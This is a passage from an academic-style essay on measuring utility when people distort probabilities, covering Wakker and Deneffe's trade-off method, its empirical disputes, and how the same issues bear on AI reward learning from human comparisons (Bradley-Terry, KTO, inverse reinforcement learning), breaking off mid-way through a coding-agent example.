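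A defender of correction could avoid relying on the inner agent by looking for the consistent preferences closest to the person's actual answers, but "closest" can mean different things. The woman with linear utility said that $42 was as good as an even chance of $100, and that a 79% chance of $100 was as good as $50. Under expected utility, both answers imply concave utility, so a single curve fitted to them will be concave. If the analyst instead removes her probability weights and loss aversion, the result is a straight line. Both sets of preferences are consistent, so we can't tell from consistency alone which is hers.

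Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest use of the formula. A doctor who has to decide for an unconscious patient needs one set of utilities, and may adjust conflicting answers to get it. They compare the doctor to an economist whose model of unemployment gives every worker one home. The economist has to assign one address even to people who have two homes or none, but doesn't claim to have discovered where they really live. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker sometimes defend their method in a similar way. They admit that the existence of true preferences is controversial, and say their assumptions are the best they can think of when someone must decide using "quick and dirty data".

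On this view, a hospital could use the same formula, but it could not claim that the corrected utilities are what patients really think. The choice of λ would be partly a convention. If a treatment ranked first with one reasonable value of λ and second with another, the hospital could not tell from the patients' answers which treatment was better.

### Utility without lotteries

If people's answers didn't reflect anything stable, different ways of measuring utility would have no reason to agree after the analyst corrected for probability weighting. In *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) compared trade-off answers with judgments that involved no risk.

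The researchers interviewed 50 economics students in Cachan individually and dropped three who seemed not to understand the task. The other 47 first gave a trade-off sequence of six steps, starting at 5,000 French francs. Each step used an event with a probability of one third and gauge outcomes of 1,000 and 2,000 francs. The students then judged strength of preference directly. If a student's first trade-off answer was 8,000 francs, he stated the amount that would improve on 8,000 francs as much as 8,000 improved on 5,000. He then repeated this from each new amount. If both methods measure the same utility, the two sequences should match.

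| Average answer in francs | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off method | 8,048 | 11,002 | 14,244 | 18,023 | 22,165 | 26,810 |
| Strength of preference | 8,048 | 11,482 | 15,076 | 19,268 | 24,210 | 30,161 |

The two sequences have the same first step by design, and none of the later differences between them was significant (p-values between 0.118 and 0.211). The curves also have similar shapes. The third answer lies 42% of the way from the start to the sixth answer in the trade-off sequence, and 40% in the other sequence.

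This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two methods measure the same thing. The strength-of-preference answers were higher at all five steps where they could differ, by 12% at the last. Answers varied so much between students that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of this size. The amounts were hypothetical, and none of the tests on individual students was significant.

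The students might also have used the same shortcut in both tasks. To check this, Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 34 of them certainty-equivalence questions, which have a different format. The utilities again agreed with the trade-off method when the chance of the better prize was one in three, which people on average weight about correctly, but not when it was two in three. On average, the students found 13,329 francs as good as a two-thirds chance of their sixth trade-off amount, with 5,000 francs otherwise. Expected utility gives 13,329 francs a utility of 0.67, but the trade-off sequence reaches that utility at about 18,000 francs. When the researchers used a typical weight of 0.51 instead of 0.67, the discrepancy was no longer significant. The trade-off sequence reaches a utility of 0.51 at about 14,500 francs.

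Peep Stalmeier and Thom Bezembinder had found similar agreement for health in 1999. They asked about the percentage of time a person suffers from migraine and compared direct judgments with certainty equivalents analysed with prospect theory.

Abdellaoui and colleagues think trade-off questions and direct questions about strength of preference produce similar answers because a person answering a trade-off question is already judging how strongly she prefers one amount to another.

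The agreement suggests that the utilities left after removing the weights describe how people value the outcomes themselves, which makes it more reasonable to use them in advice. It also makes the third position less plausible for money, although a person with fairly stable views about amounts of money may have none about a year in a wheelchair. The agreement does not settle the dispute with Buchak, who also separates the value of outcomes from attitudes to risk.

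### Noise and complexity

The correction formula assumes that people who overweight a 10% chance do so whenever they consider one. William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Lise Vesterlund tested this in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks* (2010). People showed the same fourfold pattern as Tversky and Kahneman's students when they stated prices for gambles, but not when they chose between each gamble and its average payoff for certain. In the choice task, their individual choices looked much like random ones.

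If the pattern comes from how people price gambles, an analyst should correct prices but not choices, because applying weights estimated from prices would bias answers that came from simple choices. However, the choice between a gamble and its average payoff is often close, and random errors are most likely to hide a real attitude to risk in close choices. People also choose rather than state prices in Allais's problems, and their choices clearly depart from expected utility.

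Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber connect the pattern to people's doubts about their own answers. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), they asked people to value lotteries and then say how sure they were that each valuation was close to the lottery's true worth to them. The less certain people were, the less their valuations responded to the probabilities. Enke and Graeber argue that people who are unsure how to use a probability stay close to an intermediate default. For example, someone who moves every probability one fifth of the way towards 50% treats a 90% chance as 82% and a 10% chance as 18%. Making the lotteries harder to evaluate strengthened the effect.

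On this account, the size of the correction should depend on the person and the question. An analyst could ask each patient how sure she is of her answer, then correct confident answers very little and uncertain ones more. The same patient's answers would need less correction after practice. Average probability weights from another experiment would be unsuitable unless its participants found the questions equally hard.

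Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared lotteries with riskless versions he calls deterministic mirrors. If a lottery offers a 10% chance of $25, its mirror pays 10% of $25 for certain, or $2.50, but describes the payment in pieces so that it looks like the lottery. Attitudes to risk cannot affect a mirror's value, which can be found by simple arithmetic. People nevertheless valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. They overvalued the mirrors of unlikely gains, undervalued those of likely ones, and showed apparent loss aversion even where they could not lose anything. Those who made the largest errors with mirrors also tended to show these patterns most strongly with lotteries.

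If this is right, it supports correcting the patient's answer in full. Nobody can defend valuing a certain $2.50 at $4 as a reasonable attitude to risk, so if the same process produces a value of $4 for the lottery, that is probably a mistake too. Mirrors might even let the analyst tailor the correction to each person. If someone values both the lottery and its mirror at $4, the analyst could attribute the whole departure to complexity, but if they value the mirror at $2.50, complexity explains none of it and the dispute with Buchak remains.

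The main criticism is that many participants may not have understood what a mirror was. People who mistake a mirror for a lottery will value it like one, so their answers would not be evidence about complexity. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025, and the research blog Data Colada published an account of their work. About 75% of the participants had made at least one error in the training questions. When the critics excluded them and looked at the median answers of the rest, the pattern in the mirrors seemed to disappear.

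Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects to their use of the median. Among participants who made no training errors, the average answers still show the pattern in the mirrors, and statistical tests still detect it. Both results can be true if most of these people valued mirrors correctly and a minority made large errors in the usual direction. A correction based on Oprea's average would then overcorrect the majority's answers, and one based on the median would leave the minority's errors in place. In a separate reply to Data Colada, Oprea denies that he rejected prospect theory as a description of behaviour and says he is asking what kind of behaviour it describes.

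This dispute affects the trade-off method less than it affects the correction formulas. If complexity makes a client treat a 50% chance as 42% in every question, that distortion cancels out like any other decision weight. But complexity can still bias the results if it affects the amounts he states. A client who finds large sums hard to judge may keep his later answers too close to familiar amounts, which makes the later steps too short and hides some of the curvature in his utility.

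### If rank makes no difference

Prospect theory could also be wrong about how the weights work. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested whether an outcome's weight depends on its rank. In a typical question, a lottery paid $24 with a 30% chance, $18 with a 30% chance, and X with a 40% chance. They raised the $24 to $29 and asked participants how far the $18 could fall before they would prefer the original lottery. In some questions X was above $29, and in others it was between $18 and $24.

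When X moves from the top to the middle, $24 becomes the best outcome. With the 1992 weights and linear utility, the weight on $24 rises from 0.16 to 0.32, so the acceptable reduction in the $18 should nearly double, from about $1.76 to $3.41. Bernheim and Sprenger found no evidence that the weights were even modestly sensitive to rank.

Wakker (2023) argues in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* that the changes were too small for people to think about carefully. He cites Ramsey, who warned in an essay published in 1931 that small bets introduce a "reluctance to bother about trifles". The layout also made it easy to ignore X because it was the same in both lotteries, and someone who ignores X cannot respond to its rank. Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* that the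 answers reflected such shortcuts rather than preferences.

Bernheim and Sprenger ran a second experiment without a common outcome, but Wakker thinks it was more complicated and still used trivial amounts. He prefers a 2007 experiment in which he, Enrico Diecidue and Marcel Zeelenberg changed outcomes by at least €20. Its results mostly supported rank dependence, although some weights changed when ranks did not. Bernheim and Sprenger defended their work in 2023, and Wakker (2024) accused them of fallacies and miscitations, so the dispute remains open.

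If each probability instead has its own weight regardless of rank, splitting a prize into many slightly different ones can greatly increase a lottery's value. In Wakker's example, a lottery has a 1% chance of paying nothing and 99 separate 1% chances of paying very slightly more than 1. With the 1992 weights, each of those chances counts for about 5.5%, and the lottery is worth 6.9, more than six times its best prize. Bernheim and Sprenger acknowledge that this is a serious flaw and suggest that people may also dislike lotteries with many outcomes. Wakker argues that such a dislike cannot repair the theory.

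The basic trade-off sequence remains valid whether or not the probability weights depend on rank, because the weights cancel in both cases. If the weights don't depend on rank, the analyst can also place the gauge outcomes inside the sequence. A client should then pass the check that places them there, and the analyst could no longer blame a failure on ordinary probability weighting.

Measuring the weights is more vulnerable, because the calculation assumes that the two outcomes' weights add up to one. Suppose the √x client gives each half of an even chance a weight of 0.42, regardless of rank. He would value an even chance of $706 or $100 at about $237 instead of $288, and an analyst who assumed rank dependence would calculate a weight of 0.32. Setting the worse outcome at $0 avoids this error, because an outcome with no utility adds nothing to the lottery's value, whatever its weight. The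 2001 correction formulas already avoid it in questions where the worse outcome is death and its utility is truly zero.

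## What reward learners ask people now

AI developers also infer what people value from their choices, but they seldom ask about lotteries. To train a chatbot, they typically show someone two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model that scores answers, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Asking which answer is better gives people no probabilities to misjudge. But without a lottery, developers need another way to measure how much better one answer is than another, and their method measures something different from utility.

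### From comparisons to rewards

The standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)]).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Solving for the rewards gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P(A over B) / P(B over A)],

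so the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds. If people choose A three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is 1.10.

The reward model is usually a neural network that takes a request and an answer and outputs a number. Developers fit it by adjusting the network until it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made, as *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as a binary logit, a standard statistical model of choice. Developers then train the chatbot to maximise its average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

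*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that comparisons do not determine the zero of the reward scale, because adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities. The constant can differ between requests, since people compare only answers to the same request. The unit is not arbitrary, because a difference of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that people choose the answer with the higher reward. The unit therefore depends on how consistently people choose.

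*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the quantitative use of these ideas to Ramsey's 1931 essay. Ramsey measured utility from gambles, but the standard comparison in reward learning does not use them.

### Consistency and importance

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. Answer A gives the right dose, B gives the right dose but contains a spelling mistake, and C gives a dangerous dose. People choose A over B only 95% of the time because a few miss the spelling mistake, and they choose B over C only 95% of the time because a few don't notice that the dose is wrong. Each difference in reward is then 2.94, so B has a reward of 0.5 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1.

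We could then ask one of these people what chance of A, with C otherwise, would be as good as getting B for certain. She might say 99.9%, because she would accept very little risk of a dangerous dose to avoid a spelling mistake. If she follows expected utility, B has a utility of 0.999.

This difference matters when the chatbot can take risks. Suppose one way of answering always produces B, and another produces A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. The second has the higher average reward, 0.6 against 0.5, so training favours it. But always producing B has the higher expected utility, 0.999 against 0.6.

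Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate the same criticism with a similar pair of errors in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. People will almost always choose the corrected answer, whether the correction fixes an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so Bradley–Terry treats the two corrections as equally important.

The shape of the formula also affects the spacing. An analyst could assume that errors follow a normal distribution instead of using the logistic curve. The table sets both scales so that they agree when 75% of people choose the better answer.

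| Share who choose the better answer | 60% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in reward, logistic | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 4.60 |
| Difference in reward, normal | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.09 | 2.68 | 3.79 |

Analysts can hardly distinguish the logistic formula from the normal one using people's choices. If 75% of people choose A over B and 75% choose B over C, the logistic formula predicts that 90% will choose A over C, and the normal one predicts 91%. A lottery question avoids this problem because the analyst only needs the probability at which the person is indifferent, and symmetric errors don't change that probability.

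*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews proofs that the standard fitting procedure recovers the true parameters when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Those parameters match utility only if the typical size of people's errors, measured in units of utility, is the same in every comparison. Butler, Isoni and Loomes found that the size of people's errors depended on what they were comparing, so this condition is unlikely to hold.

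Whitfill and Slocum note that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, so developers seldom observe how consistently people choose one answer over the other. If the network were trained on a single choice alone, the difference in reward would grow towards infinity, because a larger difference always makes that choice more probable. The difference stays finite because the network also has to fit choices between similar answers, and because developers limit the training. Some of the spacing between rewards therefore depends on which answers the network represents as similar.

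Pooling answers from many people adds another source of error. If 60% strongly prefer a blunt answer and 40% just as strongly prefer a gentle one, the blunt answer's reward is only 0.41 higher, the same as if everyone were nearly indifferent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the pooled score as the product of an aggregation rule rather than a neutral human preference.

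### Asking for strength directly

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model if its data consist only of choices between pairs of answers. A developer may have to accept worse answers to some requests in exchange for better answers to others, and the choices don't show which exchanges are worthwhile. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model by Direct Preference Optimization, which uses the comparisons without a separate reward model, the fit improved on average but worsened for 27 of the 100 test comparisons they tracked.

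One proposal is to ask people how much money they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five people gave such amounts for over 25,000 pairs of answers, and reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with a mean squared error 56% smaller than a model trained on choices did. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model was trained on amounts of money.

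The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same, which is a reasonable approximation for small sums. But the amounts may still not have the right spacing for decisions under risk, a problem Wakker and Deneffe warned about with direct ratings. People may also find it hard to say what avoiding a dangerous dose is worth to them.

*ResponseRank* (2025) instead ranks comparisons by how strong the preference is, so that a strong preference implies a larger difference in reward than a weak one. This generally produces different rewards from Bradley–Terry. It still cannot compare requests of different kinds if the data never connect them, such as when people rank preferences about code only against other preferences about code.

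The impossibility proof covers choices between answers that people are sure to get. People still only have to choose when the options are lotteries, but their choices can reveal how strongly they prefer one answer to another, as the spelling example shows. To compare the strength of preferences across requests, the lotteries would have to include answers to more than one request.

### When outcomes are uncertain

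Other AI systems take actions whose outcomes are uncertain. A robot may bump into someone, and a program that edits files may delete the wrong one. A person choosing between two plans for such a system has to weigh the chance that each will fail, even if nobody states a probability, and she may give that chance too much or too little weight.

Developers often show people recordings of what a robot did instead of stating the chances of each outcome. But a recording shows only one possible outcome. If a robot cuts across a busy corridor and happens to hit nobody, a viewer may approve of the result or object to the risk. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares formulas for predicting such judgments. Some predict that people will prefer the recording with the best outcome, while one based on regret predicts that they will prefer the recording with the best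 decisions. Developers must assume one of these formulas to infer a reward from people's choices.

Probability weighting can cause large errors here. Suppose a woman considers a collision as bad as a 25-minute delay, and every minute of delay equally bad. With the 1992 weights, she treats a 1% chance of a loss as 4%, so she would accept a delay of up to one minute to avoid a 1% chance of a collision. (Both outcomes are losses, so λ cancels.) A developer who assumes she maximizes expected utility would infer that she considers a collision as bad as a 100-minute delay. If the robot later faces a 25% chance of a collision, it will wait up to 25 minutes to avoid it. The woman would wait up to about 7 minutes, and a robot that maximized expected utility with her true utilities would wait up to 6.25 minutes.

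### Modelling the distortion

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tried to prevent this kind of error by putting prospect theory inside the Bradley–Terry formula. Their simulated robot moved among pedestrians and could choose from seven actions, such as stopping or turning left. They ran each action 50 times in each scene to sample its possible outcomes, then scored each outcome on five features, including progress towards the goal and collisions. Simulated users, some following expected utility and others prospect theory, compared the actions.

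The researchers then fitted two models to the choices. One assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the rewards together with the parameters of prospect theory. The second model led to better actions when the users followed prospect theory, and its advantage persisted as the number of comparisons grew. The first did better when the users followed expected utility, because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

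We would expect a model to do well when the simulated users follow the same theory. Tung and colleagues also compared each model's chosen action with the one the simulated user would choose, distortions included, so a model can succeed by predicting the user's choices without recovering what she values. They also put Tversky and Kahneman's γ of 0.61 into a different weighting formula, which gives a 1% chance of a gain a weight of 0.079 instead of 0.055. They describe their results as preliminary and leave tests with people to future work.

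Earlier researchers used prospect theory to predict behaviour, which is an easier task. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people to imagine driving towards a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, but stopping would make them late and also lead to a fine. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was the better choice on average, yet most people preferred to stop. Prospect theory predicted their choices more accurately than a model in which people usually maximise average reward but make random errors.

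In a second study, a robot arm used prospect theory to predict which cup a person would reach for as the two stacked cups together. People finished the task more efficiently with this robot and preferred working with it. The robot can use these predictions to stay out of a person's way whether or not the person's caution is a mistake. Kwon and colleagues also specified the rewards in advance, so their studies didn't test whether prospect theory helps to recover them.

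Reinforcement learning can also include reference points and loss aversion. In Q-learning, an agent estimates how good each action is and updates the estimate after seeing the result. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, changed the update so that good and bad surprises could have different effects. Their version fitted people's behaviour significantly better than ordinary Q-learning.

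Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, worked in the opposite direction, using observed behaviour to infer such an agent's parameters, including its loss aversion and how its sensitivity falls as gains and losses grow. They tested the method on a simulated grid and on a model of passengers deciding whether to accept a ride at the current price. The rewards in the passenger model came from a ride-sharing company's data, so that test did not involve the full difficulty of separating unknown rewards from unknown distortions. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) continues this descriptive work with simulated prospect-theory agents that play repeated games.

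### Removing the distortion

*Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects* (Hines and Larson, 2010) is the closest precedent in AI for using Wakker and Deneffe's idea. Hines and Larson wanted a program to ask a user a few questions and then choose a risky option for her. An existing program asked standard-gamble questions until it could guarantee that its choice was within 0.01 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested this program on simulated users with the 1992 utility and weighting functions for gains. The guarantee failed in 31.5% of the runs, and in 12.5% the shortfall exceeded the guaranteed limit by more than 0.1.

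They considered using a trade-off sequence instead, but its steps are all the same size, and a program may need to know about an outcome that falls between two steps. Their own method starts by finding a probability p* that satisfies

w(p*) = ½ × w(1 − p*).

The program then takes two outcomes whose utilities it knows, s and a better one t, and asks for the outcome v that makes these lotteries equally good:

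(t, p*; s) and (v, 1 − p*; s).

The chance of v has twice the weight of the chance of t, so v must improve on s by half as much as t does. This puts v halfway between s and t in utility. The program can then keep halving whichever interval matters most for the decision.

With the 1992 weights, p* is about 24%. The woman with linear utility finds a 24% chance of $100 as good as a 76% chance of $50, each paying nothing otherwise. The program correctly records $50 as halfway between nothing and $100. An analyst who assumed expected utility would divide 0.24 by 0.76 and give $50 a utility of 0.32.

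To find p*, the program first constructs an outcome twice as good as the best one on offer, using two questions like those in the trade-off method. It then asks whether the user prefers a chance p of that outcome or a chance 1 − p of the best one, and adjusts p after each choice. This stage took 14 questions on average. After five further questions, the program's choice was typically only about 0.01 worse than the best option. For simulated users who followed expected utility, the method also reduced uncertainty faster than standard gambles did, not counting the preparatory questions.

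The simulated users always answered exactly. Hines and Larson acknowledge that real people may not be able to compare such lotteries precisely enough to determine p*. An error in p* affects every later answer. If the program settled on 30% instead of 24%, each supposed halfway point would lie 60% of the way up. A trade-off sequence doesn't have this weakness, because it never needs a particular weight. Hines and Larson's method also covers only gains, although they say that extending it to losses would be easy.

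### Copying the distortion

Ethayarajh and colleagues borrow from prospect theory to train chatbots. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses answers that people have individually marked as good or bad. It gives each answer an implied reward, which measures how much more likely the chatbot has become to produce that answer since training began. KTO then passes these rewards through an S-shaped curve centred on a reference point, which is roughly the average implied reward of the chatbot's own answers. Like Tversky and Kahneman's utility function, the curve flattens away from the reference point in both directions.

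KTO leaves out probability weighting because people who judge a chatbot's answer never see the probabilities of its other possible answers. By default, it also leaves out loss aversion by giving good and bad answers the same weight. When Ethayarajh and colleagues counted bad answers twice as heavily as good ones, a ratio close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, the model's score on difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 30.5. Counting good answers twice as heavily as bad ones instead reduced it to 45.3. They suggest that a heavier weight on bad answers may work better when avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

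KTO matched or outperformed Direct Preference Optimization on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and removing its reference point lowered scores on reasoning and mathematics by about four points each. These results show which formula trains a better chatbot, but they don't measure how people value outcomes. The people who marked the answers never chose between risks, and KTO doesn't correct their judgments for any bias.

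Later work has used the same idea in other settings. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factually accurate, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) draws on it to train agents from recorded behaviour. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) goes further by including probability weighting when it uses prospect theory to evaluate plans in which each step can have several results.

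An agent that plans this way will be as averse to a rare accident as the typical person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. A user would want this only if she agreed with Buchak that weighting probabilities can be rational.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that comparisons fitted with Bradley–Terry cannot show which outcomes people see as losses, which matters for any attempt to add a reference point afterwards. Suppose two answers to a request have rewards of 1 and 3. Bradley–Terry predicts that people choose the better answer 88% of the time, and it predicts the same if we subtract 4 from both rewards, giving −3 and −1. But if the reference point stays at 0, the subtraction turns both gains into losses.

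### What behaviour cannot show

Collecting more data does not solve the general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what someone does. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. They ask whether an observer who knew exactly what she would do in every situation could work out her rewards.

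The woman who finds $42 as good as an even chance of $100 may have curved utility, or she may underweight even chances. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Her choice is therefore also compatible with hating money and being consistently bad at avoiding it. They prove the result by choosing a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the given behaviour.

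Preferring simple explanations does not rule out these absurd ones, because they are simple too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the rewards. If she cares about nothing and just behaves as she does, the program is hardly longer than one that describes only her behaviour. If she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always plans badly, the program is only slightly longer than the one for the sensible explanation.

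These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is short. The claim that the true explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments about how complicated human biases are. Even if the conjecture is false, an observer needs some assumption about how a person's values lead to her choices, and her choices alone cannot supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption.

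*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in comparison data. Without further restrictions, a choice could reflect the reward, how much attention people paid, or a default such as a liking for familiar formats. The Bradley–Terry model can sometimes reveal a problem because it requires the logarithms of the odds to add up. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, then 90% must prefer A to C. Differences in attention will usually break this pattern, but a steady liking for short answers can fit it exactly. The reward model will then fit the data but reward brevity, even where people would prefer the longer answer if they considered it carefully.

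Developers have to assume some model of behaviour, so they need to know how wrong it can be before the inferred rewards become misleading. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study this question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). In the collision example, a mistaken weight for one small probability made the inferred penalty for a collision four times too large. The error is hard to spot if all the questions involve a 1% chance, because the wrong rewards predict those answers perfectly. It shows up only when the robot faces a larger risk.

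In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) relax the usual assumption that people already act almost optimally. They consider people whose choices approach good ones as they learn. They prove that an observer can infer the rewards with guaranteed accuracy in some of these cases, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. Their approach suits mistakes that disappear with practice, so it would not help with someone who keeps overweighting small chances however often she faces them.

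### How the trade-off method narrows the explanations

Wakker and Deneffe's method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by restricting the planner without specifying it completely. It assumes only that a person chooses the lottery with the higher weighted sum of utilities, and that the weights are positive and stay the same between questions. These assumptions rule out the planner that ignores the rewards and the one that always aims for the worst result.

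The weights cancel, so there is no need to specify their size. But Tung and colleagues have to assume particular formulas for the probability weights and for the value of gains and losses, and errors in those formulas can affect the estimated rewards.

A client's answers can contradict these assumptions but cannot prove them, since a planner that ignores utility and reproduces his answers would also pass every check on the sequence. We reject that planner as an explanation of his choices because we already believe people choose things partly because they value them.

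## Designing trade-off questions for a reward learner

Nobody appears to have trained a reward model on trade-off questions. Wakker and Deneffe tried their method on people, but a developer would have to add several untested steps to use it. The main obstacle is that the respondent must name the outcome that makes two lotteries equally good, so the outcomes must vary in small steps. Money and time do, and so does the number of errors in a program, although only in whole numbers. Written answers don't, so if one answer is somewhat better than another, there may be no third answer that is better again by exactly the same amount.

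A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by describing outcomes by a quantity that can be adjusted. If a coding agent's mistakes matter mainly because they take hours to repair, the developer can use an ordinary trade-off sequence over hours of repair. Wakker and Deneffe note that outcomes can themselves be uncertain, so "a patch that may fail next month" can count as an outcome. But a dangerous medical answer has no natural equivalent in hours, so the developer needs a different version of the method for such outcomes.

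### Choices instead of matches

Wakker and Tversky (1993), in *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, show how to compare differences in utility without adjusting anything. Suppose a rater prefers (X, p; r) to (x, p; R), but prefers (y, p; R) to (Y, p; r). If s and t are the decision weights, the first choice implies

s × [u(X) − u(x)] > t × [u(R) − u(r)],

and the second implies

t × [u(R) − u(r)] > s × [u(Y) − u(y)].

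The middle quantity is the same in both, so dividing by s leaves

u(X) − u(x) > u(Y) − u(y),

whatever the weights are.

In the medicine example, answer A gives the right dose, B gives the right dose with a spelling mistake, and C gives a dangerous dose. A coin flip decides what the rater gets. On tails she gets answer A and a payment of $5 or $25, and on heads she gets one of the answers without a payment. She would accept B instead of A on heads if that raised the payment on tails from $5 to $25, but she would not accept C instead of B for the same increase. The difference in utility between B and C is therefore larger than the difference between A and B. Ordinary comparisons could fail to show this, because people choose A over B about as consistently as they choose B over C.

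Wakker (2026), in *Suggestions for Presenting Tradeoff-Consistency Preference Conditions*, recommends this version for some experiments because preferences are easier to measure than indifferences. He finds the original easier to understand, because readers of the new version have to remember which way each preference goes.

Another advantage is that no answer becomes part of a later question, so the developer can write all the questions in advance, errors don't build up, and raters gain nothing by overstating. But two choices show only which difference is larger, not by how much. If the rater takes the extra $20 both times or neither time, the choices don't even show which difference is larger, and the developer has to try a different payment.

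### Keeping the weights constant

The weight s cancels only if it is the same in both choices. Under prospect theory, this requires much the same two conditions as a trade-off sequence:

- The gauge outcomes r and R must both be at least as good as X, x, Y and y, or both be at least as bad.
- X, x, Y and y must all be gains or all be losses. The reference point itself can count as either.

Rank-dependent utility requires only the first condition, and expected utility requires neither. Wakker and Tversky show that the gauge outcomes can lie on opposite sides of the reference point, because only the four outcomes being compared need the same sign. The medicine questions meet the first condition because the right answer with a payment is better than any answer alone.

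In an example from Wakker and Tversky, a person betting on a coin is just willing to take $11 on heads and $20 on tails instead of $10 on heads and $21 on tails, but she won't take $31 on heads and $20 on tails instead of $30 on heads and $21 on tails. Under expected utility, going from $10 to $11 must be worth more to her than going from $30 to $31. But if she gives the worse outcome of each lottery twice the weight of the better one, going from $30 to $31 could be worth three times as much as going from $10 to $11. Heads brings the worse outcome in the first choice and the better one in the second, and this change in rank halves its weight.

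The inference also requires the reference point to stay the same across choices. Wakker and Tversky assume that it does and leave changes in the reference point for other work.

### A model of noisy choices

Real raters sometimes choose differently when they see the same question twice. A developer can allow for this by putting the trade-off comparison inside the logistic formula that Bradley–Terry uses. The probability that a rater chooses (X, p; r) over (x, p; R) is then

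P = 1 / (1 + e^−β{s × [u(X) − u(x)] − t × [u(R) − u(r)]}),

where β measures how consistently she chooses. The developer estimates the utilities, the weights and β together from all her choices. This model is a proposal and still needs testing on people.

The choices cannot determine everything in the formula. Multiplying all the utilities by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, which is harmless because the unit of utility is arbitrary. If some outcomes appear only on heads and others only on tails, doubling s and halving every utility difference on heads also leaves every prediction unchanged. The reward learner can still infer from the choices how the differences on heads compare with one another, which is what it needs, but it cannot infer s or t.

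To estimate the ratio of s to t, the developer has to use some outcomes in both places. For example, he could compare a low and a middle difference on heads against the same high gauge, then use the middle difference as the gauge for the low one. Even then, he can't tell from the choices why the rater has that ratio. A rater who underweights even chances, one who thinks the coin is biased and one who pays too little attention to heads could all give the same answers. The reason doesn't matter for an agent that maximises expected utility, but it would matter to someone who agrees with Buchak and wants the agent to adopt the rater's attitude to risk without her mistakes.

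Loss aversion is harmless if all the outcomes on heads are losses, since λ then multiplies every difference and becomes part of s. If they include both gains and losses, λ multiplies only some of the differences. The developer then can't tell whether the rater dislikes an outcome because it is very bad or because she sees it as a loss.

### A coding agent that may break things

Suppose a coding agent can hand a task back untouched or attempt it, and an attempt either finishes the code or leaves it broken. If finished code has utility 1 and broken code has utility 0, the agent should attempt the task only if its chance of finishing exceeds the utility of untouched code.

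To one programmer, untouched code is $100 worse than finished code, and broken code is another $400 worse. Her utility for money is a straight line, so untouched code has a utility of 400/500, or 0.8. The developer doesn't know this and asks her to choose between two options:

- The agent finishes the task on heads. On tails it finishes the task and she gets a $50 credit.
- The agent leaves the code untouched on heads. On tails it finishes the task and she gets a larger credit.

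A second question changes the heads outcome from "finishes" to "leaves untouched" in the first option and from "untouched" to "broken" in the second. The developer asks each question with several credits.

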